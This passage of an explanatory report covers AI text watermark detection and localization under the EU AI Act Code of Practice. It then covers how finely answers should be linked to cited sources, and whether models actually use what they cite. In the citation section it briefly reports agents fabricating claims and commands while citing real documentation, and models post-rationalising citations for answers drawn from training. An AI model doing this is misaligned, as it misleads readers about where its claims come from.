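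Better designs need much less text. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that its detector recovered identifiers of up to 24 bits almost every time, and for most models this held even in texts of 127 tokens. But a detector must also recognize when text has no watermark. *XMark* (2026) warns that a decoder may produce a message even from unmarked text, and calls this a common problem for all such methods. Its detection tests allow a false positive rate of 10%, which would be far too high for accusing anyone.

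A provider can also identify customers without embedding a message, by giving each customer a different key and checking which one matches the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't distinguish this from a single shared key by testing. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation, but outsiders can't verify this.

### The 200-token rule in the EU Code of Practice

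Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). That grace period has ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

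Providers can show compliance through a voluntary code published in June 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It requires an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens but exempts "very short text", which its glossary defines as text that in many cases is too short to watermark with even basic reliability. For now that means fewer than 200 tokens, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

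Most other content needs two layers of marking, a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Free-form text, such as a chat message, needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Text in a PDF or Word file can carry metadata, so the report would have needed both layers if the agent had produced it as a PDF.

The 200-token limit determines when a provider must apply a watermark, not when a detector will find it. Under the Code, detectors should have low error rates, but it sets no figure. At 200 tokens, Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed 61% of watermarked texts. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge the weakness by letting providers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic currently offers its detector to eligible organisations in a private preview.

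Providers may also log the text their systems produce and check a disputed passage against the log. Under the Code, logging is optional and cannot replace marking. It would help most with short texts, since a provider could look up a 25-token sentence that is too short for a watermark test to give a clear result. But a match on a common phrase would prove little, and a verbatim search would miss a reworded sentence. The Code also limits these logs to outputs and creates no general duty to keep prompts, so the logs might confirm that a system wrote the report without showing what the employee asked for.

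### What a positive result shows

A positive result indicates that the text came from a system that used the key. It doesn't show who asked for the text, which sources the system used or whether the claims are true. If the agent runs on Claude, the supplier could learn that Claude probably wrote the report, but thousands of other companies use Claude. Linking the text to this particular agent requires the company's logs or a watermark designed to identify agents.

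A text can also test positive when its ideas came from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could end up with an AI mark if the communications team used Claude to clean it up or translate it. The risk depends on how much of the text the model writes. When Claude proofreads a text, only its corrections carry the watermark, and ten corrected words on a page are far too few for a detector to find it. A translation consists entirely of tokens the model chose, so it could test positive even though a person wrote the original.

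A negative result is even weaker evidence. The detector may miss a watermark because the text is too short or too predictable, because someone paraphrased it, or because the system that generated it uses a different key. Google's released detector therefore has a third result, "uncertain", for scores between its two thresholds.

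## Finding watermarked passages inside a mixed document

People often write part of a report and let a model write the rest. Suppose the report the supplier received is 12,000 tokens long, or about 17 pages, and employees wrote all of it except one 400-token passage, which the agent wrote. The supplier wants to know whether a machine wrote any of it and, if so, which part.

### Why a whole-document test misses the passage

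In the earlier green-list example, 65% of tokens in marked text are green, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The agent's passage therefore has about 60 more green tokens than chance would produce. Tested on its own, it has a z-score of 6.0, which about one in a billion unmarked texts would reach.

A test of the whole report counts the same 60 extra tokens. But the number of green tokens in the employees' text also varies by chance, and the variation grows with the length of the text. For $w$ marked tokens in a document of $n$ tokens, the average z-score is

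$$z = \frac{0.15w}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.3w}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The passage gives a z-score of 1.9 inside a 4,000-token document, and about 3% of unmarked documents would score at least that high. It gives 1.1 inside the full 12,000-token report, a score that about one unmarked document in seven would reach. The agent would have to write about 1,460 tokens of the report, or 12%, for the whole report to reach a z-score of 4.

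### How TextSeal searches for passages

Testing every possible passage in a 12,000-token document would take about 72 million tests, one for each pair of start and end points. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would raise a passage's p-value from one in a billion to about 0.07.

Meta's TextSeal, the watermark by Sander and colleagues, tests far fewer windows. Its windows are 64 tokens long, then 128, 256 and so on, up to the length of the document. Each window starts half a window's length after the previous one. The number of windows is roughly four times the document's length divided by the minimum passage length. With the default minimum of 50 tokens, that gives 960 windows for the report, or about 750 because the software rounds 50 up to 64.

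The detector adds up the raw token scores in every window, which takes little computing, and ranks the windows. It calculates an entropy-weighted p-value only for the highest-ranked ones. It then flags the window with the lowest p-value, blanks out its tokens and searches the remaining text again. It repeats this for up to five passages, as long as the combined evidence outweighs the growing penalty for searching.

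Finally, the detector compares three tests, each with its own penalty:

| Test | What multiplies its p-value |
|---|---|
| The whole document | Nothing |
| The single best window | The number of windows |
| Several windows pooled | The number of ways to choose that many windows, times five |

The method keeps the smallest p-value and multiplies it by three because it ran three tests. This is the only correction applied to the whole-document test, so the method loses very little sensitivity on a document written entirely by the model.

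For the agent's 400-token passage, correcting for the 960 windows raises the p-value from about one in a billion to about one in a million, and correcting for the choice among three tests raises it to about three in a million, which is still strong evidence. An 80-token fragment has a z-score of about 2.7 and a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying that p-value by 960 gives more than 1, so after correction the fragment provides no evidence of a watermark.

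These figures assume that a window fits the passage exactly, which will rarely happen. The grid guarantees only that some window covers at least half of any passage. A 256-token window always fits inside a 400-token passage, but its z-score is 4.8, and its p-value after all the penalties is about 1 in 440. The search would still find the passage at the 1% level, but by a much smaller margin.

### Dilution and fragmentation in practice

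Sander and colleagues tested the local search by placing 400-token watermarked answers in unmarked Wikipedia text. The whole-document test no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The local search still gave p-values below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens, when 3.3% of the text was watermarked.

They then cut the 400 tokens into equal fragments and scattered them through 8,000 tokens. The search found the watermark when there were up to three fragments, of about 133 tokens each, but failed when there were five fragments of 80. The whole-document test gave a p-value of about 0.1 every time, because it doesn't take into account where the marked tokens are.

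The model in this experiment chose its words unusually freely, which strengthens a watermark. With the 65% signal, splitting the watermarked text into even three fragments would prevent detection. One 133-token fragment has a p-value of about 1 in 3,800, which becomes 0.17 after correction for 640 windows. Pooling all three fragments restores the one-in-a-billion p-value, but correcting for the 43 million ways to choose three windows from 640 raises it to at least 0.2.

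Sander and colleagues' formulas don't support their further suggestion that the search could find 800 marked tokens, split into five chunks, in a document of 100,000 tokens. At the average score they assume, 1.2 per token instead of 1, the 800 tokens together have a p-value of about one in 20 million. The penalty for choosing five windows out of 8,000 multiplies that p-value by more than $10^{17}$, so the result would not be significant.

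### Marking the boundaries

A flagged window rarely starts and ends where the marked text does, and the search discards small fragments whose scores are too low to offset the penalty. TextSeal therefore draws the boundaries in a separate step, only after the main test has found a watermark. It drops the search penalties, averages the scores around each token, and labels the token as marked if the average is above a threshold.

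The main test limits how often the detector flags a document written entirely by people, but not how often it mislabels individual tokens. If 1% of unmarked positions exceeded the threshold by chance, the detector would label about 116 of the employees' 11,600 tokens as the agent's. Averaging also blurs the boundaries between passages, so a human sentence between two marked ones could easily get the wrong label.

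If a flagged window passes on its own after the full penalty, that is good evidence that it contains some marked text. If several windows pass only when pooled, the result shows that at least one of them contains marked text, but not which one.

### Why single tokens are so hard to label

A better threshold would not fully solve the problem of finding watermarked passages in a mixed document. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how well Gumbel-max watermarks can be detected and located after people have edited the text. They distinguished detection (deciding whether any watermark survives), discovery (identifying at least some marked tokens with almost no false labels) and classification (labeling nearly all tokens correctly).

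Watermarked passages are hard to find in a mixed document because most marked tokens have Gumbel-max scores much like those of unmarked tokens. An unmarked token has a 1% chance of a keyed number above 0.99. For a marked token, the chance is only 2% if the model gave it a probability of one half. The chance rises to 63% if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, but models seldom generate such tokens.

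Blanchet and colleagues turn this into exact boundaries for very long texts. Suppose that in a text of $n$ tokens, a share $n^{-a}$ still carries the watermark, the model departs from its favourite token with probability $n^{-b}$, and about $n^{c}$ rare alternatives share that probability. Leaving aside borderline cases:

- Detection is possible when $a+b<1$ and $2a+b-c<1$.
- Discovery is possible when $a+b<1$ and $a<c$.
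- Classification is never possible.

If 100 tokens in a 10,000-token text are marked, and the model departs from its most likely token 10% of the time, then $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.25. Detection needs $c$ above 0.25, or more than about 10 rare alternatives at each position, while discovery needs more than about 100. Between these thresholds, an examiner could establish that the text contains a watermark but could not reliably identify any single marked token. The numbers are only a guide, because the theorems describe what happens as texts grow without limit.

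The limits on discovery and classification apply to methods that judge each token by its own score. Methods that use neighbouring tokens, as TextSeal does with its windows, may do better when the marked text comes in blocks. Blanchet and colleagues leave that question open.

In its developers' tests, SPOT, a token-by-token method, missed most of the surviving watermarked tokens. The tests used 1,000 generated passages of 400 tokens each, with 10% to 40% of the tokens randomly replaced. Results depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, SPOT found 43% of the surviving watermarked tokens at a temperature of 1 and 12% at 0.5, where the model is more predictable. The best rival tested found 20% and 9%, respectively.

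That false positive rate would be far too high for the supplier's report. At SPOT's better detection rate, the examiner would correctly label about 172 of the agent's 400 tokens and wrongly label 580 of the employees', so more than three in four labels would be wrong.

### Controlling the share of false labels

It would be more useful to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of text reported as watermarked that isn't. *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) presents a method called BELL that does this for blocks of text and saves computation by scoring only some of the tokens.

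BELL measures evidence in e-values, which average at most 1 if there is no watermark, so a large e-value is evidence for a watermark. In the 65% example, a green token could count as 1.3 and a red one as 0.7. These average 1 in unmarked text, where both colours are equally common. BELL multiplies the e-values of the tokens it has checked in each block. It starts with a few tokens from every block, then concentrates on blocks with strong or uncertain evidence, their neighbours, and blocks close to the reporting threshold.

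To decide which blocks to report, it ranks them by e-value. In a document of $N$ tokens, it reports the largest group of top blocks in which every e-value is at least

$$\frac{N}{\alpha C}$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens in the group and $\alpha$ is the permitted false discovery rate, usually 5%. In a 4,096-token document, one 100-token block reported alone would need an e-value of 819. If the group contains 1,000 tokens, each block needs only 82. With the 65% signal, a fully marked block typically reaches 82 after about 100 checked tokens.

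Wang, Ma and Ma tested BELL on documents of 4,096 tokens, each divided into 40 blocks and containing five machine-written passages of 160 to 240 tokens. In their main test, BELL reached 90% recall after scoring 21% to 23% of the tokens, while three rival methods needed 80% to 89%. When each method could score only 20% of the tokens, BELL had a precision of about 95% and a recall of 88% to 90%, compared with about 86% and 65% to 72% for the best rival. The comparison favours BELL somewhat, because Wang, Ma and Ma had to adapt the rival methods, which were designed to scan whole documents.

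Skipping tokens helps most when scoring is slow. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal's basic scoring takes 0.007 milliseconds per token, or 0.115 when a small model supplies the weights. At the slower rate, scoring the supplier's report would take about 1.4 seconds. A company checking one document therefore has little reason to skip tokens, though one checking millions might.

A more serious problem is that ordinary e-values are not valid under the experiment's definition of a marked block. A block counts as marked only if more than 60% of its tokens carry the watermark, so one that is half machine-written counts as unmarked. A block that is exactly 60% marked also counts as unmarked, so its e-value should average at most 1, but with the 1.3 and 0.7 above it would average about 190 after 100 checks. Wang, Ma and Ma acknowledge the problem and outline several ways to build valid e-values.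 The false discovery rates they measured stayed below 5%, but the mathematical guarantee holds only if the e-values are valid under that definition.

### Estimating only how much is marked

A publisher that allows up to 10% machine-written text might need to know only how much of a document is machine-written, not where those passages are. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether this share can be estimated depends on the watermark.

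With a green-list watermark, an examiner can't tell from the token colours alone how much of a document the model wrote. If unwatermarked text is 50% green and the whole document is 57.5% green, the model might have written half of it with 65% green tokens, or a quarter of it with 80%. Both produce the same data, and an examiner who doesn't know how strongly the watermark affected the text can't tell them apart, however long the document is.

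Gumbel-max scores contain more information, because marked tokens rarely have very low keyed numbers. In 12,000 unmarked tokens, about 1,200 should have a number below 0.1. If a mixed document of the same length has only 900, a simple estimate is that $1 - 900/1200$, or 25%, of its tokens carry the watermark. This estimate is too low because predictable tokens can have low numbers even when marked. Li and colleagues correct for this with scores from a comparable open model.

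In one test, the corrected estimate was off by 0.4 percentage points on average at a temperature of 1 and by 3.9 points at 0.7. Labelling individual tokens and counting the labels gave errors of 25 and 12 points at the same temperatures. Each test used 500 continuations of 500 tokens, and the estimate for a single document is much less precise. For the simple estimate above, chance alone produces a typical error of about 2.4 points in 12,000 tokens and 12 points in 500.

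The estimate also measures how much watermark evidence survives, not the share of words the model wrote. If each token's score depends on the three tokens before it as well, changing one token can spoil four scores. Replacing a random 10% of the tokens in a fully machine-written text would then leave only about 66% of the scores intact. A publisher who read that as "one-third human" would greatly overstate the person's contribution.

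### What an examiner can say

For a page of about 700 tokens, a paragraph of about 180 and a sentence of about 25, the methods support quite different statements:

| Method | A page | A paragraph | A sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document test | Nothing about a particular page | Nothing | Nothing |
| TextSeal's search | It contains marked text, with a known false alarm rate | The same, but only if the signal is strong | Nothing |
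| TextSeal's boundary labels | Roughly where the marked text lies | Probably marked, with no known error rate | A hint at most |
| SPOT | Some tokens that are probably marked | A few such tokens | A hint at most |
| BELL | Which blocks are mostly marked | The same, if the paragraph fills most of a block | Nothing |
| Proportion estimate | A rough share of the page | Too little text | Nothing |

None of these methods can show that a machine wrote the sentence about packaging. An examiner may still be able to draw a conclusion about the paragraph around it, because the complaint already identifies that paragraph and the examiner doesn't have to search for it. Tested alone, a 178-token paragraph with the 65% signal has a p-value of about 1 in 30,000. If the examiner finds the same paragraph by searching the whole report, the corrected p-value is about 0.09.

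### Choosing a minimum passage length

A company that uses such a search has to choose both the shortest window to search and the shortest passage to report. TextSeal's default of 50 tokens is a search setting, and passages that short will rarely reach the detection threshold. With the 65% signal and a 1% false positive rate for the whole 12,000-token report, a passage needs a z-score of about 4.5. The average marked passage reaches that score at about 225 tokens, and 95% of marked passages reach it at about 410, even when the window fits the passage exactly.

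Including short search windows raises the required z-score only slightly. Increasing the minimum length from 50 tokens to 200 would cut the number of windows from 960 to 240, but would lower the required z-score only from 4.5 to 4.2. The shortest window would then be 256 tokens, too long to isolate a 200-token passage. It therefore makes sense to search with short windows but promise results only for passages of about 400 tokens or more, or shorter ones if the company's own watermark proves stronger.

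The company can check its shortest window and reporting minimum by planting marked passages of known length in its own human-written documents. If the search misses 200-token passages that pass the watermark test easily on their own, or flags windows made up mostly of human text, the shortest window is probably too long. If it reports many scattered passages close to the minimum length, and they move or disappear when the windows shift slightly, the reporting minimum is too short. If documents with no planted text produce many more alarms than the chosen false positive rate allows, the software has probably left out part of the search penalty.

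## Choosing how finely to link an answer to its cited sources

A citation links part of an answer to part of a source, and designers have to choose how large each part is. In the report on returns, a footnote could cover a whole paragraph and point to one sentence of the returns memo, or cover only "cut returns by a third" and point to the entire memo. The size of the source passage determines how much a reader has to read and whether the passage makes sense on its own. The size of the cited part of the answer determines which claims the reader will think the source supports.

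### Sentences or paragraphs at the source end

Citation benchmarks usually require single sentences or short spans, because people can check a short passage quickly. Wang and colleagues tested whether language models cite well at that size. They put 585 questions about long documents to four open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model received the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and answered in short statements that cited chunk numbers. Only the chunk size changed between runs. The models produced 60,976 statements, and another language model judged the precision and recall of their citations.

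Larger chunks also contain more text. A model that cites two chunks has cited two sentences at the smallest size, but 16 if each chunk has eight. To separate the size of the pieces from the amount of evidence, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. These are the results for Llama-70B, the second largest of the four models:

| Sentences cited | F1 at the smallest size compared | F1 at the best size |
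|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1 sentence) | 0.687 (4 sentences) |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1 sentence) | 0.667 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2 sentences) | 0.677 (4 sentences) |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (4 sentences) | 0.688 (32 sentences) |

Excluding the 2–3 range, there are 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. The best chunk size was larger than the smallest in all 16, and in 12 it was four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. But in seven of those 12, four or eight sentences was the largest size possible, since a statement that cites at most 15 sentences can't cite a chunk of 16. In those seven, the score might have kept rising with larger chunks.

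Precision and recall respond differently to chunk size. When the 120-billion-parameter model cited 16 to 31 sentences, its precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues explain that models often find the right region of a document but miss the exact sentences, and with large chunks a near miss can still count as correct. Recall peaked with eight-sentence chunks and then fell, perhaps because irrelevant text in the larger chunks distracted the model. F1 was therefore highest at an intermediate chunk size.

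Chunk size hardly affected how correct the answers were. When each model moved from single sentences to the chunk size with the best citations, correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. A designer can therefore choose a chunk size for citations without worrying much about making the answers worse.

The best chunk size also depends on the task. With 16 to 31 sentences cited, Llama-70B did best with four-sentence chunks on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Its F1 fell from 0.602 with those chunks to 0.459 with 16-sentence chunks. On summaries of government reports, F1 rose steadily from 0.653 with two-sentence chunks to 0.901 with 16-sentence chunks. Evidence for a summary often lies in one long stretch, while the HotpotQA facts are far apart, so a large chunk around each one adds mostly irrelevant text.

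Choosing one size per task gives most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions in each of four datasets to find that dataset's best size, then applied it to the other half. Average F1 was 23% higher than with single sentences, about 73% of the gain from picking each dataset's best size with hindsight. A company could run the same test on its own documents.

It should also run the test before comparing models. With two-sentence chunks and 16 to 31 sentences cited, the smallest model, Llama-8B, scored 0.536, compared with 0.398 for Llama-70B and 0.393 for the 120-billion-parameter model. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B.

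### Does the score favour large chunks?

One objection is that the precision measure makes large chunks look better than they are, because it counts a chunk as relevant if any key information in it supports the statement. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences of the returns memo, and two of them fully support the packaging claim. Precision is 0.25 if the sentences are cited as eight separate chunks and 1 if they are cited as one chunk. Recall is 1 in both cases, so F1 rises from 0.4 to 1 even though the cited text is the same.

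Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this problem, because the judge reads all the cited text together. Recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations, which would not happen if large chunks only inflated the scores.

That reply shows that larger chunks are not always better, but it is weak evidence that single sentences are worse. In Wang and colleagues' own results, recall was highest at the smallest available size in seven of the 16 combinations, and in 12 it peaked at a smaller size than F1 did. Much of the case for paragraphs therefore depends on precision, the disputed measure. Counting relevant sentences instead of relevant chunks would remove the bias.

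Another weakness of the comparison is that statements citing the same amount of text may not be equally difficult. When Llama-70B had to cite single sentences, 339 of its statements cited 8 to 15 sentences, while 1,253 cited only two or three. The 339 were probably unusually broad or hard for the model to support. With eight-sentence chunks, every statement that cited exactly one chunk fell into the 8–15 range, including simple claims that needed only one sentence. This mismatch could make single-sentence citations look worse than they are.

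Even so, the experiment shows a problem with asking models to cite single sentences. When models cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. A reader checking the statement would have to look up about nine scattered sentences. Wang and colleagues give good evidence that single sentences can leave out necessary context, but their figures probably overstate how much citing paragraphs helps.

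### How quickly people can check a citation

The main argument for citing short passages is that it saves readers time. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects short passages from the sources before it writes, so that each sentence comes with the passages it is based on. Annotators took an average of 22 seconds to check summaries against these passages, compared with 47 seconds for citations to whole documents. For answers to questions, the times were 35 and 59 seconds.

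Short passages sometimes left out part of the evidence. Annotators found that the short passages fully supported 80% of the sentences in summaries, while the whole documents supported 89%. For answers to questions, the figures were 94% for the short passages and 88% for the whole documents. About 42% of the 109 sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited passage or the one next to it. Citing the surrounding paragraph would have included many of these details.

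This study's timings compare short passages with whole documents, so they don't show that a sentence is faster to check than a paragraph. People still sometimes cite the study as evidence that sentences are the best unit for human readers, as Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) do in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*.

Radevski and colleagues had 12 people judge whether answers were correct, with and without highlighted sentences in the source. Good highlights cut the average time from 171.8 seconds to 148.6 and raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.4%. Highlights from a weaker model still saved some time, but accuracy dropped to 77.3%. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. Still, a precise but wrong highlight is plausibly worse than none, because it gives readers a reason to stop looking.

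While annotating 200 statements, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with chunks of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They did not measure how much effort checking took.

Software can combine the two sizes by having the model cite a paragraph and then highlighting the most relevant sentence in it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that readers can open in steps, from a short excerpt to the wider source and then to the works that source cites. In a lab study, participants used every step and wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as a tool for chatting with papers required. Offering several sizes seems a better default than limiting every reader to one.

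### How researchers score citations

Citation scores depend on who or what decides whether a source supports a claim. Human judgement is the usual standard, but it is slow, so most large studies use a model. A common measure, AutoAIS, uses an entailment model, which is trained to detect whether one text follows from another. The score is the share of sentences or facts that the model classifies as supported. Wang and colleagues prompted a general language model instead. On the 200 statements they annotated, the model's F1 scores exactly matched those from their annotations 81% of the time, and agreement was similar for small and large chunks.

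Other checkers agree less well. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that automatic judgements differed so much that no single reported score was trustworthy. A company that relies on an automatic checker should have people judge a sample of its own citations and report how often the checker agrees with them.

A checker can also compare a claim with the wrong text. In some research systems, one agent searches for sources, another writes notes, and a third turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a fabricated claim that moved from the notes into the final report with its citations. The report summarised the notes accurately, so a check against the notes found nothing wrong. In another case, an agent invented a procedure for a cloud service, including commands that aren't in the official documentation,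 and cited the real documentation page. A citation should therefore point to the original document, and the checker should read that document rather than an agent's account of it.

A citation might also be expected to do more than support a claim. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. Averaging these scores would hide cases such as a correct answer that cites the expected documents but was not affected by them.

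### Linking part of a sentence

Most systems attach each citation to a whole sentence of the answer. Suppose the agent's report contains the sentence "The new packaging, introduced in March, cut returns by a third" and cites a delivery schedule. The schedule confirms the month but contains nothing about returns. A reader could easily assume that the citation covers both claims.

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin et al., 2025) lets readers highlight any part of an answer and ask for its source. Its example is a sentence about genetically modified food, which claims that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labels could reduce confusion and distrust. An NBC News article supports the first claim, and a STAT article supports the second. Sentences in the paper's tests contained 2.6 facts on average.

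The method first rewrites the highlighted words so that they make sense alone. In the food example, it replaces "they" with "consumers", because a passage about what some other group deserves to know would not support the claim. It then searches the sources for spans that support the rewritten claim. If the original answer has sentence-level citations, the method can limit its search to the cited text.

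Hirsch and colleagues used summaries with human-made source links to estimate how many characters a reader would have to read for each combination of sizes:

| Size at the source end | To check one fact | To check one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 128 | 231 |
| Sentence | 279 | 485 |
| Document | 4,680 | 7,227 |

When citations point to spans in the source, checking a single fact instead of a whole answer sentence cuts the reading by 45%. (Hirsch and colleagues report 54%, but they compare source spans with whole source sentences.) Citing source sentences instead of whole documents cuts the reading far more, by about 93% or 94%. The main benefit of linking smaller parts of the answer is that readers can see which claim in a sentence has no support.

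Finding the right span is still difficult. In the summarisation test, the full set of source documents supported 84.5% of the rewritten facts according to AutoAIS, but the spans chosen by a prompted language model supported only 49.7%. For answers to questions, the figures were closer, at 71.0% and 65.4%. In a small manual check, the chosen spans supported 39% of facts in summaries and 60% in answers. The model often left out text that identified the broader subject. For instance, it found the passage listing the issues at a confirmation hearing, but not the text showing it was a Supreme Court hearing.

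A span that closely matches the highlighted words can therefore still be too small. It is safest to keep sentence-level links for the whole report and find narrower ones when a reader disputes a claim. The narrower link should show the highlighted words, the rewritten claim and enough surrounding source text to judge whether rewriting changed the meaning.

### Labelling how the source supports the claim

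Even a correct link doesn't show how the claim was derived. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to write each sentence together with links that record a document number, a sentence number and one of three labels:

- *Quotation* means that the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source sentence.
- *Compression* means that it summarises information from one or more source sentences.
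- *Inference* means that it states a conclusion that the source sentences logically support.

Suppose the returns memo records 1,500 returns in the year before the new packaging and 1,000 in the year after. "Returns fell by a third" is an inference from those two numbers. "New packaging cut returns by a third" is a much bigger step, because something else might have caused the fall. Software can check a quotation by comparing the wording, but someone has to judge whether an inference is sound. The label would tell the investigator which check the packaging claim needs.

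The labels come from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which also had a fourth category, "others", for relationships such as contradiction. Wei and colleagues dropped it because it was rare and too vague to train on. An auditor might want a separate label for contradiction, since a document that contradicts a claim can matter more than several that support it.

GenProve's F1 was 92.4 out of 100 when Wei and colleagues checked only whether it had cited the right documents. It fell to 51.2 when the exact sentence and the label for its relationship to the answer also had to match. On the stricter test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5 scored 17.9. Those two models were given only instructions, while GenProve had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset, so part of its lead probably comes from knowing the dataset's conventions. Quotation was the easiest relationship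 for the models to identify, and compression and inference were substantially harder.

People don't always agree on these labels either. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Across four parts of their dataset, agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on which sentences were the sources, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of relationship. A label is therefore a useful hint about what to check, but not reliable enough to treat as a finding.

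### Why a supporting source may not be the one the model used

The difference between supporting a claim and influencing it also matters for documents in the prompt, including those that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds and adds. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the answer also depended on the document. Attaching a matching source to an answer that came from elsewhere is called post-rationalisation.

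A correct citation is enough for the supplier, who only needs to know whether the memo supports the packaging claim. The company may need to know whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the agent took the figure from the memo. If it did, correcting the memo should correct future reports, but if the figure came from the model's training, the agent may keep writing it after the correction.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed how easily a model's citation can change. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

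The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers were no better, and one was slightly worse. The test shows that copied words can attract a citation, but it can't show which passage the model relied on for its original answer.

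Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use the documents they cite. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the documents, usually a date, replaced it throughout the documents with a false one, and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, it had relied on its training rather than the documents. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from training. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation.

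The rate depends heavily on how far the edit moves the date. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 4.6% of claims came from training when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Larger models can also notice the change. In about a quarter of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model reported the date in the documents but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so their rates could be quite different, and they may notice more of the edits.

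Abbas and colleagues then used entailment models to try to detect claims that came from a model's training, but the results were no better than chance. They consider this unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. This is true with ordinary documents, and even a perfect support checker would approve the citation. But the documents in their experiment gave a different date from the claim, which a good checker should have caught. The result therefore also shows that these checkers are poor at spotting a changed date.

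### Testing use by removing text

A common way to estimate whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see how the probability of the answer changes. If $D$ is the set of passages in the prompt, $d_i$ is one of them and $y$ is the answer, the effect of removing $d_i$ is

$$a_i = \ln p(y \mid D) - \ln p(y \mid D \setminus \{d_i\})$$

Suppose the model gives "third" a probability of 0.6 when the returns memo is in the prompt and 0.1 when it isn't. The effect is $\ln(0.6/0.1)$, or about 1.8, so the memo mattered a lot. If the probability without the memo were 0.55, the effect would be only about 0.09.

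A small effect might mean that the memo is irrelevant, that another file in the folder contains the same figure, or that the model learned the figure in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) illustrates the last case with a page of software documentation. The page correctly states that a command works in an older version of the software, but it gets a low score because the model would have given the same answer without it. A company that discarded passages with low scores could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

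Trinh and colleagues compared how four methods ranked the same passages before and after training a model on related material. A reliable method should rank the passages similarly both times. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods also failed to distinguish passages in the training material from passages new to the model.

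Smaller units make removal tests harder. If two neighbouring sentences both give the figure for returns, removing either one changes little, so each looks unimportant. Removing the whole paragraph would reveal their effect. Because of this fragmentation, an investigator should test paragraphs or documents before single sentences.

Small units also require more tests. ContextCite, a widely used method, repeatedly removes random sets of sentences and fits a simple equation that estimates each sentence's effect. *Tokengeist* used it on conversations with a median of 77 sentences but made only 64 removals. With more unknowns than observations, many sets of scores would fit equally well. The method picks one by assuming that most sentences have no effect, so a sentence that mattered can end up with a score of zero. Grouping the sentences in fours would leave about 20 unknowns.

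Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents one that estimates the effect of removing each token individually. The number of extra model runs depends on how much error the investigator will accept, not on the prompt's length. This guarantee assumes that the model is stable in a particular mathematical sense. A faster algorithm doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because it still estimates the effect of removing one token at a time.

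### Which unit detects answers from training best

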